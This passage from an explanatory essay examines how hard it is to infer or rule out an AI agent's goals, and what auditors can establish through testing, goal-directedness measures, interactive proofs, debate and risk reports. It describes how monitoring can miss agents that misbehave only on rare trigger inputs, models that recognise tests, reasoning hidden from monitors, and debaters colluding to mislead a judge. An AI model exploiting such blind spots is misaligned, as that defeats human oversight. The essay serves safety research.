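Considering every plan for 44 steps may still take too long. With two actions and two observations, there are $4^{44}$ possible histories, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$. Going through them at a billion per second would take about ten billion years. Yet the method runs in polynomial time if we fix the discount factor at 0.9 and the error at 1%, because $A$ actions and $O$ observations give $(AO)^{44}$ histories, and the exponent doesn't grow with $A$ or $O$. A problem in P can be infeasible to solve, and NP-hard problems can be easy on the inputs people care about.

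Accepting approximate answers also lets more goals fit. If we accept a goal for the tiger machine whenever the machine's total is within 5 of the best possible, the penalties for meeting the tiger that fit its behaviour range from about 25 to 160, instead of 29 to 123. The machine with swapped outputs still fits none of them. Its total is at least 97 below the best for every penalty, so a rough calculation is enough to rule out the whole family of goals for that machine.

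### When approximation is just as hard

Without discounting or informative observations, accepting a small error may not help. As we saw, estimating the best total reward to within a fixed fraction is PSPACE-hard for some partly observed tasks. Golowich and colleagues report that estimating it to within a fixed amount is also PSPACE-hard, even when each reward is between 0 and 1. This doesn't contradict the 44-step calculation, because here the number of steps that matter can grow with the size of the task.

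Inferring the most probable goals can be hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Suppose an organiser books a restaurant only if her forty yes-or-no goals satisfy a logic puzzle. Once we see the booking, any combination of goals that doesn't solve the puzzle has probability zero. An algorithm that always found a combination at least a billionth as probable as the best one would therefore solve the puzzle. In 2011, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij warned cognitive scientists that approximation doesn't in general make intractable Bayesian models tractable.

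We might instead settle for getting most of the organiser's goals right. A short argument shows that even 60% can be too much to ask:

1. Add 1,000 extra goals that must all have the same value as the first of the forty.
2. Ask the algorithm for an answer that agrees with some solution on at least 60% of the 1,040 goals, which is 624 of them.
3. At least 584 of those must be among the extra goals, so the majority value of the extra goals is the value of the first goal in that solution.
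4. Fix the first goal at that value, and repeat the process for each of the others.

Forty rounds are enough to solve the whole puzzle, if it has a solution. So in the worst case, getting 60% of the goals right is about as hard as getting all of them right. Approximation works better when something else limits the problem, such as discounting or a small number of possible goals.

### What is left of the argument

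Worst-case hardness counts most against the idea that a single method could work quickly for every system. Unless P equals NP, no such method exists for the NP-hard versions of the question, and for the undecidable versions no method works for every system, however slow. Worst-case hardness implies much less about a particular system. Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true even if SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could be true with an algorithm too slow to use.

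Methods that usually work are more useful for finding a goal than for ruling goals out, because ruling them out still requires searching the whole family of candidate goals or proving that none of them fits. Many SAT solvers can prove that a logic puzzle has no solution, and a separate program can check the proof. But for some puzzles, every proof of the kind these solvers produce is exponentially long.

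## What an auditor of AI agents can establish

An auditor judging an AI agent's goals may only be able to give it inputs and read its outputs. With more access, the auditor can change the agent's circumstances, simulate its environment or get help from a more powerful AI. Each of these lets the auditor establish more, but ruling out unknown goals remains difficult even with them.

### Testing from outside

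Some behaviour is too rare to find by testing, as with the machine that plays chess only after one particular sequence of 30 inputs. Suppose an AI agent receives 50 yes-or-no inputs and departs from its assigned goal after only one of the $2^{50}$ possible sequences. If every sequence is equally likely to be that one, $q$ different tests find it with probability $q/2^{50}$, so a billion tests have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Language models have far more than $2^{50}$ possible inputs.

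Random tests can show that an agent rarely misbehaves, but even at a rate below one in a million, an agent that handles a billion tasks could misbehave nearly a thousand times. The result holds only if the tests resemble real use, and it doesn't protect against someone who knows which input history triggers the misbehavior and enters it on purpose. More generally, deliberately hidden properties of a system can be infeasible to detect.

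*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives a small example of how test results can mislead. A decision tree classifies images of handwritten digits, each represented as 16 blocks with four possible brightness levels per block. Simas asked how many blocks are needed to reproduce all the tree's decisions. Eleven were enough for 510 test inputs, but fifteen were needed for all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two inputs that differ only in that block but are classified differently. Some of the possible inputs look nothing like handwriting, so the count of fifteen matters only if the classifier might receive them.

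The tree has 121 leaves, and each leaf gives one answer for a simple range of inputs, so Simas could cover every case by comparing at most 7,260 pairs of leaves instead of running the tree 4.3 billion times. But if the classifier is an arbitrary circuit, checking whether even one input can be ignored is coNP-complete. An auditor who wants to show that an agent ignores an input indicating that people are watching faces the same problem.

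### Changing the agent's circumstances

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe may block the water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

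$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose we usually put the cheese on the left instead, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. In both cases, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to left is adapting to the consequences of its actions.

A further experiment shows what the mouse cares about. We make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that draws a diagram of which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, including these:

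- Agents find out about every change and respond optimally.
- If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it doesn't switch for no reason.
- Only decisions adapt to their consequences in this way.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The first assumption is a strong one for AI agents, because an agent that fails to adapt may lack a goal or may not have worked out what to do. The search for causes can also require a very large number of experiments. In its basic form, for each variable, it fixes all the others in every possible combination. With 30 yes-or-no variables, that could take about 16 billion experiments. Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient methods exist.

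The definition classifies the tiger machine differently than Biehl and Virgo's does. If we swap what the two doors do, the machine behaves as before, so it isn't an agent in this sense. The machine and its designer together are an agent, because the designer would have built a different machine if they had known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to thermostats and to AI systems whose training has finished. To test a training process, an auditor would have to repeat the training after every change. A language model with fixed weights might pass the test without retraining, since the auditor can describe the change in its instructions and see whether it adapts.

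MacDermott and colleagues object that the result depends on how the auditor labels the variables. The method distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. An auditor can describe the same situation with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only when they are included.

### Scoring an agent in a known environment

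If the auditor can run different policies in the agent's environment, they can use MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is a measure of how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random.

A goal alone doesn't predict how competently a system will pursue it. For every level of success that is possible, the method therefore takes the most random policy that achieves that level. When the system can see the whole state, these policies choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ measures how well things are expected to go after that action, and $\beta$ represents competence. A $\beta$ of zero gives random behaviour, and a large $\beta$ gives nearly optimal behaviour. The score of policy $\pi$ for goal $U$ is

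$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the predicted policy and $|A|$ is the number of actions.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average log-probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Predicting 50% gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids it gets the same score, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead.

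To calculate the score for a known goal, the algorithm guesses a value for $\beta$ and computes the predicted policy. It then raises $\beta$ if the real system achieves more than the predicted policy does, and lowers it if the system achieves less. This always leads towards the best $\beta$, because the prediction's accuracy has a single peak as $\beta$ varies.

If the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network and $\beta$ together. The score may then have many peaks, and the algorithm may stop at a low one, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score. A high score shows that some goal predicts the behaviour well, but a low score may just mean that the algorithm missed a higher peak.

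MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, the scores fell towards zero. They also extended the target from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's score for the true goal fell because the larger target made the task easier, so doing well was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. Its score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its moves better than the true goal did.

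The score also depends on which goals the auditor considers. If goals may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes tells us little. If the auditor leaves out what the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. One theorem states that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. An auditor can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal in its short-term effects, as long as the description of tomorrow includes everything relevant.

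MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may be intractable for large problems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. It depends on whether a policy is close to optimal for many "sparse" reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations. They tested it in small, artificial tasks.

### Measurements on language models

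Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities when someone gives them a goal. Their score is

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from up to five that were each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%. The researchers first asked the model just to measure a block, to find out how accurate it could be, and then simulated 10,000 towers built with that accuracy. A model scores 0.5 if its measuring skill would allow towers of 17.2 cm but it builds towers of 16.1 cm, which is halfway between 17.2 cm and the 15 cm average for a random pair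 of blocks.

None of the eight models tested in spring 2025 clearly reached a score of 1 on this task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about them. Newer models have since replaced all eight and may behave differently.

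The method estimates what the model could do from its results on simpler tasks, assuming that it performs as well as it can on those. This avoids the hardest part of checking optimality, which is finding the best possible policy. The method tests only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to finish quickly or keep their answers short, so a low score could indicate a competing goal.

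Arghal and colleagues later used a model's beliefs to interpret its mistakes. They trained a small neural network to reconstruct a language model's beliefs about a grid from its internal activity as it moved around. The reconstructed map was blurred, but it located the model and its goal to within about two squares on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many failures came from false beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some matches must be coincidences, since two of the four directions are often equally good. Across all moves, slightly more were right on the real grid (87%) than on the reconstructed map (82.5%). When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, so it isn't clear that the model uses the map they found.

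### A powerful but untrusted helper

An auditor might ask another AI to find a policy that does better than the agent's. If the helper finds a small one, and tables describe the task, the auditor can quickly confirm that it is better, which refutes the claim that the agent acts optimally for the goal. If the helper finds nothing, the auditor learns little, because the helper may be incompetent or dishonest. A proof of optimality would settle the question, but in partly observed tasks there can't always be a short one unless NP equals PSPACE. (Some improved policies are also too large to write down.)

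Around 1990, computer scientists discovered that a checker who can ask questions doesn't need a short proof. The simplest version involves counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. Suppose the conditions are "$x_1$ or $x_2$ is yes" and "$x_2$ is no or $x_3$ is yes". Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, the formula

$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)(1 - x_2 + x_2x_3)$$

equals 1 for each solution and 0 otherwise. There are four solutions, but suppose the helper says there are five.

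1. The auditor asks for the sum of $g$ over all values of $x_2$ and $x_3$, as a formula in $x_1$. The true answer is $2x_1 + 1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. To support the false claim, the helper has to give a different line, such as $3x_1 + 1$, whose values add up to 5.
2. The auditor chooses a random value for $x_1$ from a very large range, say 17. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so the helper's value is almost certainly wrong. Here it is 52 instead of 35.
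3. The helper must now defend a false claim about a sum with one variable fewer. They repeat these steps for $x_2$ and $x_3$.
4. At the end, the helper has claimed a value for $g$ at a single point. The auditor calculates it and discovers the lie.

With a helper answering questions, an auditor can check a claim about 100 variables in 100 rounds instead of searching through $2^{100}$ cases. Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. An auditor could therefore check that a machine is optimal for a partly observed task with a limited number of steps, even if working this out unaided would take exponential time. But the auditor needs an exact description of the machine and the task, and the helper has to be able to solve the problem.

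In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They showed that, if both AIs argue as well as possible, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE. For example, in a debate about the tiger machine, the defender says that no policy can expect a total above 19.4, and the challenger says that some policy can expect at least 1 more than that.

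In each round, the challenger names an action, and the defender has to state a limit on the later total for each possible observation. The judge checks that these limits are consistent with the previous one. The challenger then picks the limit that seems most wrong, and the next round starts from it. If the first limit was too low by 1, a good challenger can always find a limit in the next round that is too low by at least 1/0.95. The error can keep growing by this factor each round, reaching about 230 after 106 rounds. Since no policy can earn more than 200, the defender must then be claiming that none can earn more than about −30. The judge knows this is false, because listening forever earns −20. If the first limit was correct, an honest defender never has to say anything false. The judge follows only one of about $10^{82}$ possible 106-step paths.

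Debate relies on at least one AI being able and willing to expose the other's mistakes, so it can fail if the two cooperate to mislead the judge. The 2018 result puts no limit on how much computation the debaters need. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent that can do exponentially more work. These debates cover questions that a polynomial-time computation could answer with some human judgement. As far as anyone knows, they do not cover checking optimality in the hardest partly observed tasks.

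Another problem is obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many plausible parts and neither side can tell which part is wrong. In 2025, the same three researchers proposed a protocol in which one AI splits up the claim and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these estimates. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute also outlined how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. Their argument requires, among other things, that training makes the system good at debating, that the system stays honest once in use, and that people use it only where they can tolerate some errors.

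### Building agents that are easy to check

An auditor has much less work if the builder supplies evidence along with the agent. For the robot mower, the expected total from each state is enough evidence. For a partly observed task, the builder could provide an argument like the one that covered every possible lead in the tiger task. Builders can also choose agents that always halt, or tasks for which such arguments exist.

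Another option is to control which inputs each part of the agent receives. Proving that a complicated program ignores an input is hard, but no proof is needed if the program never receives it. A drone's route planner that gets only a map and an address can't behave differently because a camera has spotted an inspector. Simas makes the general point that building a response from chosen inputs shows that those inputs are enough, though perhaps not that all of them are needed. Inputs are harder to restrict for a language model, because the wording of a task may reveal that it is a test.

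Simas also shows that some kinds of structure make audits fast. For example, if a decision depends on small checks arranged in a tree, an auditor can confirm in time proportional to the tree's size that an input doesn't matter. But someone must supply the structure and verify that it is correct. Preserving the structure while building the system is easier than recovering it later from a finished circuit.

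Levine calls on mathematicians to develop designs and training methods that let systems learn the same task in a more understandable way. AI development may be heading in the opposite direction. Levine notes that safety work currently relies on reading the reasoning that models write out, and that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down. Easily checked systems may also perform worse. Simas's decision tree identified only 76.7% of its test digits correctly, although it worked from very coarse images.

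### The evidence about current models

In practice, developers rely mostly on tests and on what they know about training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly meaning dangerous unintended tendencies present in most situations. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how the current models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour. According to the report, each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't all share the same weakness. For example, a model that recognises tests might undermine several of them at once.

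For misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. This makes sense because a few thousand tests can reveal a tendency that is present most of the time but may easily miss one that depends on rare inputs. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

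Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. But they called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or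 redacted it but did neither. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that will weaken as they improve.
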